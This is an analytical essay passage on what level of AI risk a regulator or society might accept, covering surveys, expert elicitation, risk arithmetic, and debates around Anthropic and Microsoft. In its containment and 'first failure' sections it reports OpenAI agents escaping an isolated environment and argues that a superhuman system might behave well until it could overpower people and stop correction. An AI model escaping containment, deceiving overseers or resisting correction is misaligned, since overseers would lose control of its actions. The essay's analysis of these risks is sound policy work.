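Many people use AI even though they expect it to harm privacy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, found that 79% had used AI at least once in the past month and 69% expected it to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years. The share expecting this harm was also 69% among heavy users and 68% among people who had not used AI that month, so frequent users don't seem to worry less about privacy.

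By Starr's reasoning, these users have accepted the risk. But someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has accepted, at most, the risks of that use. Giving up the chatbot would hardly reduce the danger that a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Some people also use AI because their employer expects it. Use is better evidence of acceptance when the same person benefits, bears the risk and can refuse. A Waymo passenger comes close to meeting these conditions, but a pedestrian in front of the car has not chosen the risk.

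The Copenhagen hospital department let the program sort patients without immediate supervision, although the program's known error rate was almost twice what staff said they would allow. Specialists later read every X-ray, a layer of checking that the survey question didn't mention. People who reject a 13% error rate for an AI program on its own might accept the same program with a good check behind it, and a survey could test this by describing both the program and the check.

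### Experts' estimates of catastrophe

There is no historical data on AI catastrophes, so researchers ask experts to estimate the probability, a method called expert elicitation. The organisers define the event and a deadline. In careful versions, experts write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, then exchange reasons and revise. Organisers in fields such as volcanology also ask test questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well. Estimates of human extinction can't be tested this way, but forecasts of nearer events can show which experts are badly overconfident.

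In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was about 16%, because some people gave very high figures. When the question was limited to outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. The two medians can't both describe the same belief, because an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause.

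Experts can disagree widely about AI risk even after long debate. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) exchanged arguments for months. At the end, the median AI specialist still gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a period of a few years before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Individual estimates vary much more. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was above 10%, according to The Straits Times.

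The way a question is asked can greatly change the public's estimates of risk. The institute also asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who gave odds, after seeing examples of other rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

Such variation can make a risk threshold almost meaningless. Suppose a government permits a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years. Three experts estimate the chance without further safeguards at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. (All these numbers are invented.) The safeguards must reduce the risk by

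required factor = estimated risk ÷ permitted risk

If each independent layer stops 90% of potential catastrophes, the choice of estimate determines how many layers the government should demand:

| Estimate the government uses | Estimated risk | Required factor | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10% | 1,000 | 3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4% | 337 | 3 |
| Middle, or geometric mean | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
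| Lowest | 0.001% | None | 0 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three estimates. Forecasters often prefer this kind of average because one extreme answer affects it less. Here, the choice between two reasonable averages changes the required factor more than 30-fold, a larger change than making the government's limit ten times stricter would cause.

Companies would prefer the lowest estimate and their opponents the highest, so a government would need to decide in advance whose estimates count and how to combine them. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk, and the government should set this rule then too. The problem is much smaller for driverless cars, because Waymo and the insurers' institute give almost the same figure for the reduction in injury crashes.

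### What a regulator may permit

Regulators sometimes forbid risks that people willingly take. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin under the Delaney clause because it caused tumours in rats. Many consumers objected, including people with diabetes, and Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. The label worked as a compromise because each buyer could decide whether to take the risk.

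Regulators often set stricter limits on imposed risks, as people in Starr's data seemed to. But the difference can be far smaller than his factor of 1,000. HSE's ceiling for the public is ten times lower than its ceiling for workers.

Most Americans want someone other than the AI companies to make these decisions. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system.

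However, people who support a regulator's power to set limits may still disagree with a particular limit. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. A regulator that wanted public backing for a limit would have to explain the risk, give its estimate and the range of expert disagreement, and ask people about that specific limit.

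## Arguments for and against accepting a stated risk

A risk limit can be a mistake even if the public supports it. Supporters of stated limits mainly point to what happens when laws or customers demand perfection. Opponents point to harms that nobody could repair, and they distrust whoever sets the limits. Several of these arguments are strong for a hospital's prescription system but weak for superhuman AI, or the reverse.

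### What people use instead

When a regulator refuses an AI system, people keep using whatever they had before. If the older arrangement does more harm, refusing the AI increases the total harm, even if the AI is far from perfect. Suppose the hospital's AI and its two checks let 60 dangerous prescriptions a year reach patients, and doctors writing by hand would let through 200. A zero-error rule that kept the AI out would let 140 more dangerous prescriptions reach patients each year. RAND makes a similar argument for releasing driverless cars early.

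A regulator usually has more than two options, though. It could refuse the system until the hospital makes its checks independent, which would cut dangerous prescriptions from 60 a year to 20. If the hospital would never do this without pressure, a year's refusal leads to 140 extra dangerous prescriptions and then prevents 40 a year, so it takes three and a half years of use to prevent as many as it caused. If the hospital would improve the checks anyway while using the system, refusal has no benefit.

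The argument is harder to apply to frontier AI because nothing frontier AI would replace carries a comparable risk of extinction, so the argument's defenders have to point to benefits that a delay would postpone. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable and said that AI could speed up medical progress, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he is right, a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have helped prevent, but those have to be compared with the deaths that a hasty release might cause.

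### Limits that an auditor can check

If audits are supposed to identify the systems that most need improvement, a stated limit on errors is more useful than a promise of perfection. A single error breaks a promise of perfection, which makes a violation easy to audit, but no number of clean tests can confirm that the promise has been kept. A hospital with one dangerous prescription a year and a hospital with a thousand have both broken it, so an auditor can't use it to distinguish them. With a limit of 60 dangerous prescriptions a year, the auditor can plant errors, estimate how many get through and report how far the hospital is from the limit.

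Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained in October 2026 that milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI. In The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*, he asks for independent evaluators and a legal duty to write incident reports. Milk is a good example of a stated limit, because the model rules that American states follow allow up to 20,000 bacteria per millilitre in pasteurised milk, and inspectors can measure the count.

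Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, so auditors of such a limit have to examine an argument, which is possible but less conclusive. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. METR could criticize the method only because Anthropic had written it down.

### Reported errors and serious errors

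Regulators learn about many errors from the companies that make them. If a company faces the same penalty for every error, it benefits from hiding the ones nobody else has noticed, and neither its rivals nor the regulator can then learn from them. Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have usually waived the fine or suspension for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

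Careless companies might use such a system to escape responsibility. A law can deal with this by penalising concealment heavily while leaving victims free to sue. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force took roughly this approach in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, it demanded immediate disclosure and threatened unspecified consequences for delay or inadequate repairs. Companies can't tell from this how an honest report of a serious error would affect them, which weakens the incentive to report. Several AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 without any promise of leniency, so fear of punishment doesn't always prevent disclosure.

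A limit that takes account of severity also lets people concentrate on the worst errors, whereas a rule that treats a misspelt name and a lethal dose as equal violations gives the hospital no reason to do so. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have time to review a tenth of all drafts closely, and the tenth involving high-risk drugs contains 80% of the potentially fatal errors. Reviewing those drafts would cover eight times as many potentially fatal errors as spreading the reviews evenly across all drafts.

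Ranking harms gives power to whoever does the ranking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic's safety policy has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk draws attention away from military AI systems that already help to kill people. A regulator could address both complaints by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, so that a company couldn't use its work on bioweapons to excuse a faulty chatbot.

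### Assuming that the model is compromised

Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, argued for designing around failure in an essay of 10 October 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He notes that engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. He calls models insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious" (quoted in Financial Express, *'Insider risks'*), but because any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised. He concludes that a company should assume from the start that its model is compromised, and build the system so that the model can do little damage.

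NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven governance principles. A model should not be able to grant itself permissions or be the only check on its own work. It should leave records that people can read and nobody can secretly alter. Companies should test the whole system continuously, keep its auditors independent of the model, and tell affected people promptly when something goes wrong. An authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task.

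Nadella writes that using one model to check another is useful but can leave a company with black boxes inside black boxes. According to Exame's *CEO da Microsoft pede 'freio de emergência' para IA avançada* (2026), he therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model, a security principle that dates from the 1970s.

The hospital's AI drafts about 114 prescriptions an hour. An attacker who controls it for an hour can steal every record if the AI can open the whole database, but only about 114 if it can open only the record of the patient it is working on. This restriction limits the damage even if the hospital didn't predict how the attacker would get in.

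Restrictions also make agents less useful, since companies want agents to act without waiting for permission. And they contain only models that can't get around them. OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment in July 2026, and Nadella says that more advanced models will need more advanced containment. His plan relies on a person who can halt the model, so the columnist Steve Dempsey overstates Nadella's position in The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS was a Glastonbury* when he takes it as a warning that human oversight is impossible. OpenAI's September incident is a better objection to the plan, since the run continued for over two hours after someone had begun to check it.

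Nadella can reply that containment doesn't have to hold forever if it gives people enough time to respond. This argument is persuasive for a company that wants to limit data theft or damage to its systems, but less so for a model that could do irreversible harm before somebody stops it.

### When nobody survives the first failure

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers will not get a chance to improve their safeguards after superhuman AI first defeats them. Their reasoning runs as follows:

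1. Engineers make new technologies safe largely by watching them fail and correcting the faults.
2. Engineers can test their methods of controlling AI only on systems too weak to overpower humanity.
3. Those methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, in conditions that nobody could test beforehand.
4. If the methods fail, the system will stop people from correcting it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare developing superhuman AI to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They conclude that governments should halt this development worldwide.

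Many people in the industry think developers will learn the missing lessons from smaller failures. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, used almost the same words at a summit in Dublin. If dangerous behaviour appears gradually, developers can study it in systems they can still stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a weak system's failures mainly show how weak systems fail. They would add that a system clever enough to defeat humans might also be clever enough to behave well until it could do so. The July attack partly fits both views. OpenAI rebuilt its research environment afterwards, as the optimists would expect, but it had seen signs of trouble since May and did not stop the test. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a system capable of causing an irreversible disaster would first cause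 similar disasters that people survive, and whether developers would then act on them.

People can support the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban, without accepting the whole of this argument. The ban would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but the statement does not specify an acceptable probability of failure. Tegmark, one of its organisers, also co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which allows a proven upper limit on risk instead of proof of zero risk. The ban could therefore end while some risk remained. Critics may object that scientists might never agree, which would make the ban permanent. Supporters can reply that a drug stays off the market until its maker produces the required evidence.

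### A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000

Suppose that a government accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes human extinction. If the risk stays the same every year, the chance over a century is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per year allows about a 9.5% chance that the harm occurs at least once in a thousand years. The government must also decide whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each reached that limit and their risks were independent, the chance would be about 9.5% over a single century.

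HSE's limits lead to opposite conclusions here. Each person's yearly risk of dying in the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly HSE's ceiling for members of the public. But HSE's rule for accidents that kill many people, extended to eight billion deaths, would allow one such catastrophe in 800 billion years, which is 80 million times stricter.

Expected deaths alone are a poor measure of extinction risk, because extinction, unlike road deaths, leaves no survivors, institutions or future generations. Multiplying probability by severity gives 800,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads, yet very few people would conclude that an extinction risk of this size matters less than road safety.

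Experience couldn't show that AI developers were keeping to the limit either. By the rule of three, a century without a catastrophe would support only the claim that the yearly risk is below 3%, which is 300 times the limit. Even that claim overstates the evidence, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

The cumulative risk is much smaller if the annual risk falls over time. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every ten years, the total is about 0.2% over a century and barely grows afterwards. A government might reasonably accept a temporary risk that it would refuse as a permanent one, provided it had good evidence that the risk would fall.

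Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a far lower ceiling. In December 2025, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's ratings of AI companies, he asked the companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million. That is roughly the yearly chance that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit the Earth, and it comes to 1 in a million over a century. Russell compared his figure with requirements for nuclear reactors, although it is 50 times lower than the US goal for a neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident.

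A developer starting from an estimated risk of 1% a year would have to cut it by a factor of a million to meet Russell's ceiling. That would take six independent layers, each stopping 90% of potential catastrophes, and nobody has shown that any six AI safeguards fail independently. In practice the ceiling would work as a ban until the evidence improved. Russell's supporters can accept this because they think the developer should have to produce the evidence.

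Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts from the benefits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024) he considers a society that can use AI to make its members 10% richer every year, at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and can stop whenever it likes. In his simplest model, it should continue as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones estimates that the right side is about 6 today, so the society should start. The right side grows as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives. The society should stop when the right side reaches 10.

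How long the society continues before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much to people as the last, the society continues for 40 years. Its members become about 55 times as rich, and the chance of extinction over that period is about 33%. If the value falls faster, in another standard form that economists use, the society stops after four and a half years. Its members become 57% richer, and the chance of extinction is 4.4%. Economists can't determine precisely which form is right, especially for levels of wealth that nobody has experienced.

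Under Jones's assumptions about growth and the value of life, AI development is worth starting if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is well under that limit, but it is 10,000 times Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million. Part of the gap arises because Jones's simple model describes a society that knows the risk exactly, shares the gains among all its members and makes one decision for all of them, while Russell is addressing private companies that can't justify their risk estimates.

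Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI reduces deaths from disease, because they are then exchanging one risk of death for another. Amodei's remark about his father rests on the same reasoning. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so by this rough calculation the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations, or assuming that AI would prevent fewer deaths, lowers this threshold.

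### People who bear the risk

Jones models society as a single decision-maker, which real societies are not. People may take large risks with their own lives, but most people think it wrong to impose such risks on others who haven't agreed and may gain little. On this view, if frontier AI endangers everyone, no company may decide the acceptable level of risk alone, however low that level is. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

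Anthropic told City AM that it had always been open about both the benefits and the "unprecedented risks" of AI (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This openness helps people object to the risk, but it doesn't mean they have consented to it. According to thezvi, Anthropic has also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which spreads some of the gains without giving the public a say in the risk.

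A stronger answer is that no society asks every person for consent before exposing them to a risk. Requiring it would rule out airports, power stations and most roads. Governments legislate instead, and courts compensate people who are harmed. This is a good answer for a driverless taxi service but a much weaker one for a risk of extinction, because no court could compensate anyone afterward and people in other countries have no vote on American law.

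The EU has tried to give acceptable risk a public basis through law, but Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the draft Act confused acceptable risk with trustworthiness. The European Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. The draft treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and mostly left developers to judge this before they sold the system. Laux and colleagues argue that a system and the institution that uses it become trustworthy over time, as people check them, explain them and hold someone accountable. They conclude that labelling a complex system "trustworthy" before it reaches the market makes no sense, and call the Act's sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable risks "unfounded".

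One argument against accepting a stated risk concerns public services, where citizens often can't refuse to deal with the AI. A Dutch system predicted welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, and a Danish one profiled families to find vulnerable children. Public criticism ended some such systems. If a fraud detector wrongly accuses only 1 claimant in 10,000, the agency may find that error rate acceptable, but a wrongly accused claimant who can't see the evidence or appeal has no reason to trust the detector.

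*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favourably, as a whole system of governance in which a certification mark serves as a shortcut for people who can't inspect a product themselves. Officials oversee the certification, so people would be trusting an institution more than a label. The final Act also lets authorities intervene after a system is on sale. This oversight answers part of the objection, but developers still make the first judgement in most cases, and they profit from a favourable one.

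Laux and colleagues note that experts usually know more about a technology than the public does, but cite political theorists who deny that this should give experts more political power. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports that Laux and colleagues want a more participatory approach. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also favor one in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. Participation is slow, and participants may understand little of the technical detail. However, experts can estimate how often a fraud detector will accuse innocent people, but may be no better qualified than the claimants to decide what rate is acceptable.

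### Companies that set their own terms

A risk limit restrains a company only if the company can't adjust it. At present, a frontier developer can choose the limit, estimate its own risk and select the baseline for comparison. If one of these leads to an inconvenient result, the developer can change another. Critics conclude that "acceptable risk" may mean whatever risk a company has already decided to take.

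*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses Anthropic of something close to this. Its signatories say the company warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the effort, according to its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The National counted at least 80 signatories at launch, and there are now more than 1,000.

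The signatories include Soares and Tegmark, who want to stop superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance quickly. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause. Mint reports that they also cite Anthropic's stock market filing, which presented Claude's help in building its successors as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

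Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, and not to give in to business or political pressure. Thezvi describes an earlier exchange in which Amodei answered similar criticism by listing choices that had cost the company money, including supporting California's AI safety law, delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. An independent trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board even after the share sale, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

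Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill against the charge of self-serving regulation but agreed that parts of it needed improvement. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his reply, in which Cimino says the aim was to let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi finds the defence inadequate, mainly because the bill would have overridden state laws without setting a very strong federal standard.

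Exame notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Costly decisions are some evidence of sincerity, and the dropped pledge is some evidence that commercial pressure matters, but neither shows how dangerous the models are. Amodei's promise, like Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things", doesn't specify what probability of disaster would count as safe, or how confident Anthropic must be. The critics don't specify an acceptable level of risk either.

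Defenders of stated limits can accept most of this criticism and still keep their conclusion. If the problem is that companies choose the terms, a regulator could set the limit, an outside evaluator could make the estimate, and the law could fix the baseline. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois says in an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Even if she is right, that is no reason to leave oversight to the companies alone.

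### Limits that creep and numbers that mislead

When developers compare themselves with rivals, the risk they accept can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose five developers each add an independent 1% yearly chance of disaster, for a total of about 4.9%. If one stops, the total falls only to about 3.9%. Each can truthfully say that pausing alone would leave most of the danger in place, so all five continue, although they could remove it entirely by all stopping. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as being in this position, "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to be as responsible.

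A careful company may have a reason to stay in the race if its presence makes rivals safer or helps it win stricter laws. But every company that considers itself the careful one can use the same reasoning. A limit on the industry's total risk would keep that risk from rising as more companies joined, because each developer's share would shrink. A promise to pause if the others do too would also work, provided outsiders could verify it.

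A stated risk can also make a company appear to know more than it does. The company might announce a risk of 1 in 20,000 when its experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million. NASA had this problem before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

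The managers' figure was falsely reassuring, but because it was a figure, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' estimate and the record of earlier rockets, which he couldn't have done with a bare assurance that the shuttle was safe. The lesson for AI is to publish the whole range of estimates, with the people and methods behind them, and to use the most pessimistic estimate to judge whether a system meets its limit. If the range spans five orders of magnitude, as in the invented example above, it is more honest to say that nobody knows whether the system meets the limit.

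### Bans alongside accepted risk

A ban forbids a use of AI altogether, while a zero-error requirement permits it only if the system never fails. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and accepts some risk in others. Laux and colleagues trace part of this approach to an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019. The group held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and can't be weighed against benefits. It said developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off.

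A single organisation can also prohibit some AI outright and accept failures in the rest. Microsoft's guidelines of September 2026 rule out AI models engineered to escape human control or deceive users, according to NDTV, while Nadella expects permitted models to fail and wants to limit the damage. The hospital could likewise keep its AI away from chemotherapy prescriptions and accept a stated number of errors in other prescriptions.

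Bans also leave residual risk, because some people break them. Suppose that under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a secret project would succeed, and that half of successful projects would cause extinction. The yearly risk of extinction would be 1 in 2,000, five times the 1 in 10,000 that the imagined government accepted. That might still be far lower than the risk without a ban. But supporters of a ban would need to estimate how often it would fail, and add monitoring and other safeguards to back it up.
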